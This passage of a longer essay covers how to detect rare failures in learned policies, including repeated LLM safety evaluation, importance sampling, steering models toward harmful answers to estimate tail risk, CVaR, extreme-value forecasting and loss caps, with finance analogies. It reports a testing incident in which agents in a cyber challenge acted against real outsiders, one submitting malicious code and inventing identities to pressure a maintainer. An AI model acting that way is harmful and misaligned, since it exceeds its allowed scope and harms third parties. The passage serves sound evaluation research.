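A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a safe answer nine times and an unsafe one the tenth. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) gave 5,694 prompts to two small models, first five times each and then 150 times each.

| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
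|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers, 5 tries per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Unsafe answers, 150 tries per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with an unsafe answer, 5 tries | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts with an unsafe answer, 150 tries | 1,554 | 290 |

Five tries were enough to estimate the average, but they missed half of the prompts that could produce an unsafe answer from Qwen and most of the prompts that could produce one from Gemma. Of the prompts that produced no unsafe answer from Qwen in those five tries, 16% produced one later.

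The program that judged the answers agreed with a human on only 80% of a sample. If it randomly flagged one in 1,000 safe answers as unsafe, 14% of safe prompts would seem to fail at least once in 150 tries. Only 4% of Gemma's clean prompts later failed, so the judge probably doesn't make random errors that often, at least on Gemma's answers. Some of Qwen's hidden failures may still be the judge's mistakes.

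Agents that act over many steps can fail in ways that nobody thought to score. In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed an example from its own testing. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI gave seven models a cybersecurity challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data in a simulated network, and ran it 122 times. In ten of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code to a public software project and invented several identities to press a maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

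A task score records whether the agent solved the challenge. An unsuccessful attack on outsiders would have scored the same as an ordinary unsolved run, and an attack that helped an agent find the data would have raised the score. AISI discovered the behaviour because its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. Staff then searched the records of all 122 runs.

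Ten in 122 is 8.2%. At that rate, a tester who ran the challenge 20 times would see no such run 18% of the time, even if she read every record. The combined figure also hides large differences between models:

| Model | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share | Chance that 20 runs show none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 21% | 1% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 3% | 56% |
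| Five other models | 0 of 44 | 0% | unknown |

By the rule of three, the last group's combined rate could still be almost 7%.

These percentages are rough, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left instructions and accounts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and later agents found and used them. AISI had also allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the challenge seem impossible to solve within the rules. The rate in ordinary use could be far lower, and AISI reports no clear sign of such behaviour outside testing.

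### When the average is the right measure

For many learned policies, the mean score is the right measure. A system that recommends films or sorts parcels makes thousands of small mistakes a day, but none of them stops it from running. Over many uses, the total result is close to the mean multiplied by the number of uses, so the policy with the highest mean will almost certainly do best.

A test of moderate size can also measure such a mean reliably. If every score must lie between 0 and 100, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 3.9 points with 1,000 episodes and 95% confidence. For the small robot, the margin was 300 even with ten times as many episodes, because the calculation allowed for a much wider range of scores.

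Choosing by the worst case can favor the less useful policy when the worst case is mild. A parcel sorter that scored 90 every time would have a better worst result than one that scored 100 on 97% of parcels and 0 on the rest, but it would do less useful work. If Robot A's rare failure were a broken parcel with a score of −100, instead of an injury, its true mean would be 99.98. Choosing it over Robot B would be correct, even though most tests of 1,000 trips would include no broken parcels.

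## Methods that look for the rare loss directly

A tester who waits for a rare loss needs about 30,000 trials without one to show that it happens less than once in 10,000 trials. Other methods avoid the wait, but each relies on an assumption in place of the missing experience. The tester can calculate the loss from what the player holds, make it more common in a simulator, or extrapolate from smaller failures. She can also cap the loss, so that its probability matters less.

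### Revaluing the positions

A stress test starts from a list of current holdings. The tester recalculates their value under a shock, which she can take from history or invent, so she doesn't need the fund's past results at all. The earlier seller of 200 puts has capital of 1,000 units and earns 14.7 in a calm month. One day after the sale, four shocks would cost her these amounts:

| Shock | Loss | Share of capital |
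|---|---|---|
| Index down 5%, implied volatility up from 20% to 30% | 236 | 24% |
| Index down 7%, implied volatility up to 50% | 748 | 75% |
| Index down 10%, implied volatility up to 50% | about 1,000 | all of it |
| Index down 20%, as on 19 October 1987 | at least 1,985 | almost twice the capital |

The 10% shock comes from what banks call a reverse stress test, in which the tester fixes volatility at 50% and looks for the smallest fall that ruins the seller. She can then judge whether a 10% fall is plausible, which is easier than estimating how likely ruin is.

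A stress test can estimate the size of the loss when a clean record cannot, but it does not estimate the probability. The tester assumes that her shocks are at least as bad as the one that will come, and that her pricing formula will still work on a day when hardly anyone will sell puts. The test is also useless if nobody acts on the results, as allegedly happened at LJM.

Foster and Young want investors to see a fund's positions, because a manager can copy any good record by selling puts. This seems to fail for Lo's second imaginary fund, which copies the results of selling puts while holding only shares and debt. A stress test of the earlier trader, who copies 100 puts with 3.2 units of the index, would show only the small loss from an overnight crash. If the index instead slides from 100 to 80 over the month, he keeps buying as it falls and loses about 990.

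Foster and Young are right about funds that hold the options themselves. For a fund like Lo's, the tester needs the trading rule as well as the positions, so that she can run the rule on an invented path of prices. A manager who refuses to reveal the rule could still accept a limit on his holdings. With a limit of 10 units, the slide to 80 could cost him at most 200. A learned policy is easier to examine, because a tester with a simulator can feed it falling prices and watch what it buys, even if nobody can read its rule from the network's parameters.

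### Making disasters more common in a simulator

Importance sampling, described earlier as an aid to training, also works for testing. Let P(x) be the real probability of a starting situation x, and Q(x) the probability that the tester gives it in the simulator. She runs n episodes and sets c_i to 1 if episode i fails and to 0 otherwise. Her estimate of the failure probability is

p̂ = (1/n) × Σ c_i × P(x_i)/Q(x_i).

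Suppose a delivery robot meets ice on one trip in 1,000 and crashes on 20% of icy trips and no others. Its failure rate is one in 5,000, so 1,000 ordinary test trips have an 82% chance of showing no crash. If the tester makes half of the simulated trips icy, she will see about 100 crashes in 1,000 trips. To correct for the extra ice, she gives each crash a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. Her estimate is then 100 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.0002, the true rate, with a typical error of about 9%. Ordinary testing would need about 555,000 trips to be as accurate.

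Now suppose the robot also crashes on 20% of foggy trips, that fog is as rare as ice, and that the two never occur together. The true failure rate is then 0.0004. The tester who thought only of ice has a 90% chance of seeing no crash in fog, and her estimate will then be about half the true rate. If she does see one, its weight is about 2 and her estimate rises to roughly 0.0022, more than five times too high. The estimator is still unbiased, but its average now depends on a rare, large value that most tests miss. Lam and Meesena call such methods "double-edged swords" because they can perform very poorly unless the designer tunes them to the problem.

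Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, found a way to choose the dangerous situations without an expert. An agent usually fails more often early in training, so they used records of its earlier versions to train a network that predicts the chance of failure from the starting situation. To find a failure, they drew many starting situations, picked the one with the highest predicted risk and ran the agent from there.

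To estimate the failure rate, they sampled each situation in proportion to its real probability times the square root of its predicted risk. If two situations are equally common but one is predicted to be four times as likely to cause a failure, that one is sampled twice as often. This gives the lowest variance if the predictions are right. If they are wrong, the estimate is still unbiased as long as every possible failure has some chance of being sampled.

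They tested agents that drove a simulated car and agents that kept a simulated human body standing:

| | Driving | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to find a failure, random testing (median agent) | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Episodes to find a failure, with the predictor (median agent) | 5 | 33 |
| Episodes to estimate the failure rate within a factor of three, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Episodes to estimate the failure rate within a factor of three, with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

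For the standing agent, random testing took 77 hours on average to find one failure. The guided search took 6 minutes, after 70 minutes of training the predictor.

Uesato and colleagues also tried to pick the most reliable of 50 standing agents. After random testing, 36 of the 50 had clean records, so they could only choose among those 36 at random. With the guided method, they chose an agent more than three times as reliable. An investor has the same problem when several funds all have clean records, but here the researchers solved it with a simulator.

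The method assumes that the finished agent fails in ways related to how its weaker versions failed. Uesato and colleagues showed how this assumption can go wrong with a simpler search, which reran the starting situations that had caused failures during training. The search found no failures in one standing agent because the agent had learned to handle those particular cases, although it could still fail in others.

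Training against a rare loss is harder than measuring it. Lam and Meesena study gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a policy in small steps, when the objective includes a penalty for a rare disaster. The penalty can change so sharply between risky and safe solutions that no step size works well. In their search for an extreme value of a normal distribution, small steps from a risky starting point made almost no progress, while larger ones overshot and then returned slowly. Starting from a cautious solution and using importance sampling solved the problem. Without importance sampling, each step needed 10,000 times as many samples to be equally stable.

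### Rare answers from language models

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applies importance sampling to harmful answers. The researchers first put 313 harmful requests to five models already trained to refuse them. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next word. When it generated 10,000 randomly varied answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

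To estimate these probabilities with less computation, Angell and colleagues make an unsafe copy of the model. They find the average difference between its internal activity on harmful and harmless examples, then add that difference to its activity as it writes, which makes harmful answers more common. They then weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. They also mix some of the original model into the copy so that every answer the original could give remains possible.

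The estimates match those from plain sampling but require 10 to 20 times fewer answers. In one case, 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000, whereas plain sampling would have a 95% chance of finding no instances in that many. But each estimate applies to one exact request, and an innocent rewording can change the probability by several orders of magnitude.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't use the unsafe copy. The program starts many answers at once, pauses them partway and groups them by how likely they seem to turn harmful. It then continues more answers from the small, dangerous-looking groups and fewer from the large, harmless-looking ones, while keeping each group's total weight the same.

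Suppose 100 unfinished answers each have a weight of 0.01, and two of them look dangerous. The program makes 50 copies from those two and keeps 50 of the others. The copies split the two answers' combined weight of 0.02, so each has a weight of 0.0004. If five of the copies end up harmful and none of the other answers do, the estimated probability of harm is 0.002.

Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased no matter how the program groups the answers, though poor grouping makes it less precise. The tester can also reuse the same answers if she later changes her definition of harm, whereas a copy built to produce one kind of harm may rarely produce another.

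### Choosing which tests to repeat

When each test is expensive, testers can also learn more by running the most informative ones more often. In *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026) studied 70 customer-service scenarios for an airline agent, using 824 recorded trials. They scored each scenario's impact from 1, for looking up information, to 5, for an irreversible action.

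Their program keeps a probability distribution for each scenario's failure rate. Before each trial it draws a random rate from every distribution, multiplies it by the impact score and runs the scenario with the highest result. It thus favours scenarios that have failed often but sometimes tries uncertain ones. A statistical model also predicts failure rates for untried scenarios from features such as whether they involve a payment. An oracle that knew every result in advance would find the most impact-weighted failures, and the methods found these shares of its total:

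| Method | 50 trials | 300 trials | 700 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal testing of all scenarios | 24.9% | 37.0% | 81.2% |
| Impact times observed failure rate, with occasional random choices | 82.1% | 82.5% | 99.9% |
| The full method | 86.1% | 90.1% | 99.7% |

The simple ranking achieves most of the improvement at 50 trials. The failures are also common. The reported costs imply that about 43% of trials failed under equal testing, so these results provide little evidence about disasters that happen once in 10,000 trials.

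The method could make such disasters harder to find. It saves trials mainly by avoiding the 24 scenarios that never failed, which received 2.8% of the first 50 trials instead of about a third. But each of those scenarios had at most 17 recorded trials, and 17 trials without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of 16%. The method relies on failures worth finding to appear early. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury warn that a scenario their program rarely tests is unexamined, not proven safe.

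Broadwater and Broadwater instead searched the prompts that had produced no unsafe answer in five tries, ranking them by features they shared with prompts that had already failed. The top tenth contained 25% of the prompts with hidden failures for Qwen and 19% for Gemma, compared with 10% for a random choice. The ranking helps, but a tester who checked only that tenth would miss at least three-quarters of the prompts with hidden failures.

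### Estimating the average of the worst cases

A tester may care about how bad the worst runs are as well as how often they fail. CVaR, the average result in the worst fraction α of cases, reflects both. If q is the result that marks the edge of that fraction and X is the result of one run,

CVaR = q − E[max(q − X, 0)]/α.

For H at the 5% level, q is 1, because the worst 5% of months includes some ordinary gains. The rare loss is 121 units below q and has a probability of 1%, so the formula gives 1 − (0.01 × 121)/0.05 = −23.2, as before.

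*Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to estimate CVaR with fewer tests. Most steps in a complete run have little to do with the worst results. If a tester can restart the simulator in any state, she can sample single steps from the states that matter and calculate the distribution of complete runs from them.

The program first uses a small pilot sample to estimate how the random outcomes in each state affect the final CVaR. It then divides the remaining samples among the states in proportion to the spread of those effects. On simulated tasks such as walking along a cliff edge and managing stock, the method needed a quarter to half as many samples as complete runs for the same accuracy.

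The pilot can miss a rare outcome, and the program will then take too few samples from the state that produces it. When six language models repeatedly reviewed their own answers, the basic method had a larger error than equal sampling for two of the models. Bourigault and colleagues therefore propose a version that allocates half of the samples according to how often the policy visits each state. This protects against some pilot errors, but not if the pilot also fails to show that the policy can reach the dangerous state.

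CVaR also adds less than it seems to when the disaster is very rare. Bourigault and colleagues prove that if results below the maximum are less common than α, CVaR rises and falls with the mean. Halving H's risk to 0.5% raises its mean by 0.605 and its 5% CVaR by exactly twenty times as much. For strategies with H's fixed gain, this CVaR and the true mean give the same ranking, and a track record with no losses overstates both.

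### Extrapolating from near misses

Extreme value theory estimates disasters larger than any in the record from the worst cases that are in it. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) explains that, under weak conditions, losses above a high threshold u approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution. The chance that a loss above u exceeds it by more than y is then

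(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ sets the scale and ξ how heavy the tail is. Suppose 5% of months bring a loss above 10 units and σ is 5. With ξ at 0.2, a loss above 60 units occurs once in 4,860 months. With ξ close to zero, it occurs once in about 440,000. The tester has to estimate ξ from the few losses above the threshold, so a modest error there can change the answer almost a hundredfold.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues use the same theory to predict how dangerous the worst of many prompts will be. They begin with the probability p that each prompt produces a given harmful output. A language model assigns a probability to every output, so they can measure p even when it is one in a million and use these small probabilities as near misses.

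They convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and fit a straight line between the ten highest scores and the logarithm of how rare they are. Suppose the most dangerous 1% of prompts have a p of at least 10^(−6), and the most dangerous 0.1% a p of at least 10^(−4). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and a straight line means it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts, to 2.67 and then 1.78. The worst of 100,000 prompts should therefore have a p of about 10^(−1.78), or 1.7%.

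Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their tests of this kind, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, and 34% were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of the worst ten, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

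The forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase, while a popular model may answer billions of prompts. The test prompts also came from the same source as the ones to be predicted. *Assessing Extrapolation of Peaks Over Thresholds with Martingale Testing* (2025) notes a similar restriction in the theory, which mostly covers a single variable whose observations are independent and follow the same distribution.

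Extrapolation fails when the disaster has a different cause from the bad cases in the record. Suppose Strategy S, whose monthly results have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 2, keeps its money with a broker that has a 0.1% chance each month of going bankrupt and losing all 120 units. The broker has a 79% chance of surviving 20 years. An analyst who extrapolated perfectly from the market losses in a record without a bankruptcy would expect a loss of 5.7 units in the worst month out of 1,000. The bankruptcy also has a one-in-1,000 chance each month, but its loss is more than twenty times as large, and more years of market losses would not reveal it. In the same way, testing a model with prompts that all use one kind of trick can't show how it will respond to another.

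### Limiting the loss

An owner who caps the loss needs to know less about its probability. Suppose H's owner pays 0.3 units a month for protection that limits the total loss in a bad month to 20. A good month now brings 0.7, and the mean is 0.99 × 0.7 − 0.01 × 20, or +0.49. The break-even loss probability rises from 0.83% to 3.4%. By the rule of three, the run without a bad month needed to show a positive mean falls from 363 months to 89, and the chance of such a run rises from about 3% to 41%. A loss of 20 also leaves the owner with 100 units, so she can continue and learn from it.

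The price of the protection makes all the difference:

| Version of H | Good month | Bad month | Mean | Clean months needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | +1 | −120 | −0.21 | 363 |
| One-sixth of the size | +0.17 | −20 | −0.035 | 363 |
| Protection for 0.3 a month | +0.7 | −20 | +0.49 | 89 |
| Protection for 0.8 a month | +0.2 | −20 | about 0 | 303 |

The protection saves 100 units in one month out of 100, so it is worth about 1 unit a month. At a price of 0.3, its seller loses money on average, perhaps because he judged the risk from a record that contained no such loss. At a fair price, H's mean would return to −0.21. A cap can prevent ruin whatever it costs, but it makes a losing strategy profitable on average only if someone else underestimates the risk.

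An option seller can protect herself by buying puts with a lower strike. If the seller of 200 puts with a strike of 90 also buys 200 with a strike of 85, she can lose at most about 986 units at expiry, just less than her capital. On the day when the index falls to 93 and volatility jumps to 50%, she loses 347 instead of 748. At a volatility of 20%, each put she buys costs 0.004, and she receives 0.073 for each put she sells. But crash protection is popular, and if buyers pay a price that implies 25% volatility, the cost rises to 0.028, more than a third of her income.

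A smaller position limits the loss without relying on anyone else, but it reduces the gains in proportion. If H's owner keeps another 120 units in cash as a reserve, she can survive one loss, and her chance of ruin within ten years falls from 70% to 34%. Her gain in a good year also falls, from 10% of her capital to 5%, though her average result in units doesn't change. All these limits also make a record look worse. In a ranking by observed average, a protected H that gains 0.7 a month comes below every unprotected H that has not yet had a loss.

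For a learned agent, the equivalent is a limit on what it can do. If a payment system limits an agent to spending 20 units a month, the agent cannot spend 120, whatever it has learned. The limit must apply to the monthly total, because a limit on each payment would still allow many small ones. It will also block some legitimate payments, and it doesn't prevent harm by other routes. The agents in AISI's cybersecurity challenge could act against outsiders because the test gave them internet access.

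An investor who limits the loss doesn't need to know its probability, but has to assume that the limit will hold on the worst day. An order to sell if the index falls to 95 does not guarantee a price of 95 if the market opens at 80. A firm that sells protection against a crash may go bankrupt in that crash. If H's protection failed to pay in half of the bad months, the mean would fall from +0.49 to slightly below zero. People can also get around limits, as Nick Leeson did with false trades. An owner with ten accounts, each limited to a loss of 20 units, can still lose 200 units in a single crash, because the limit applies to each account and not to the total.
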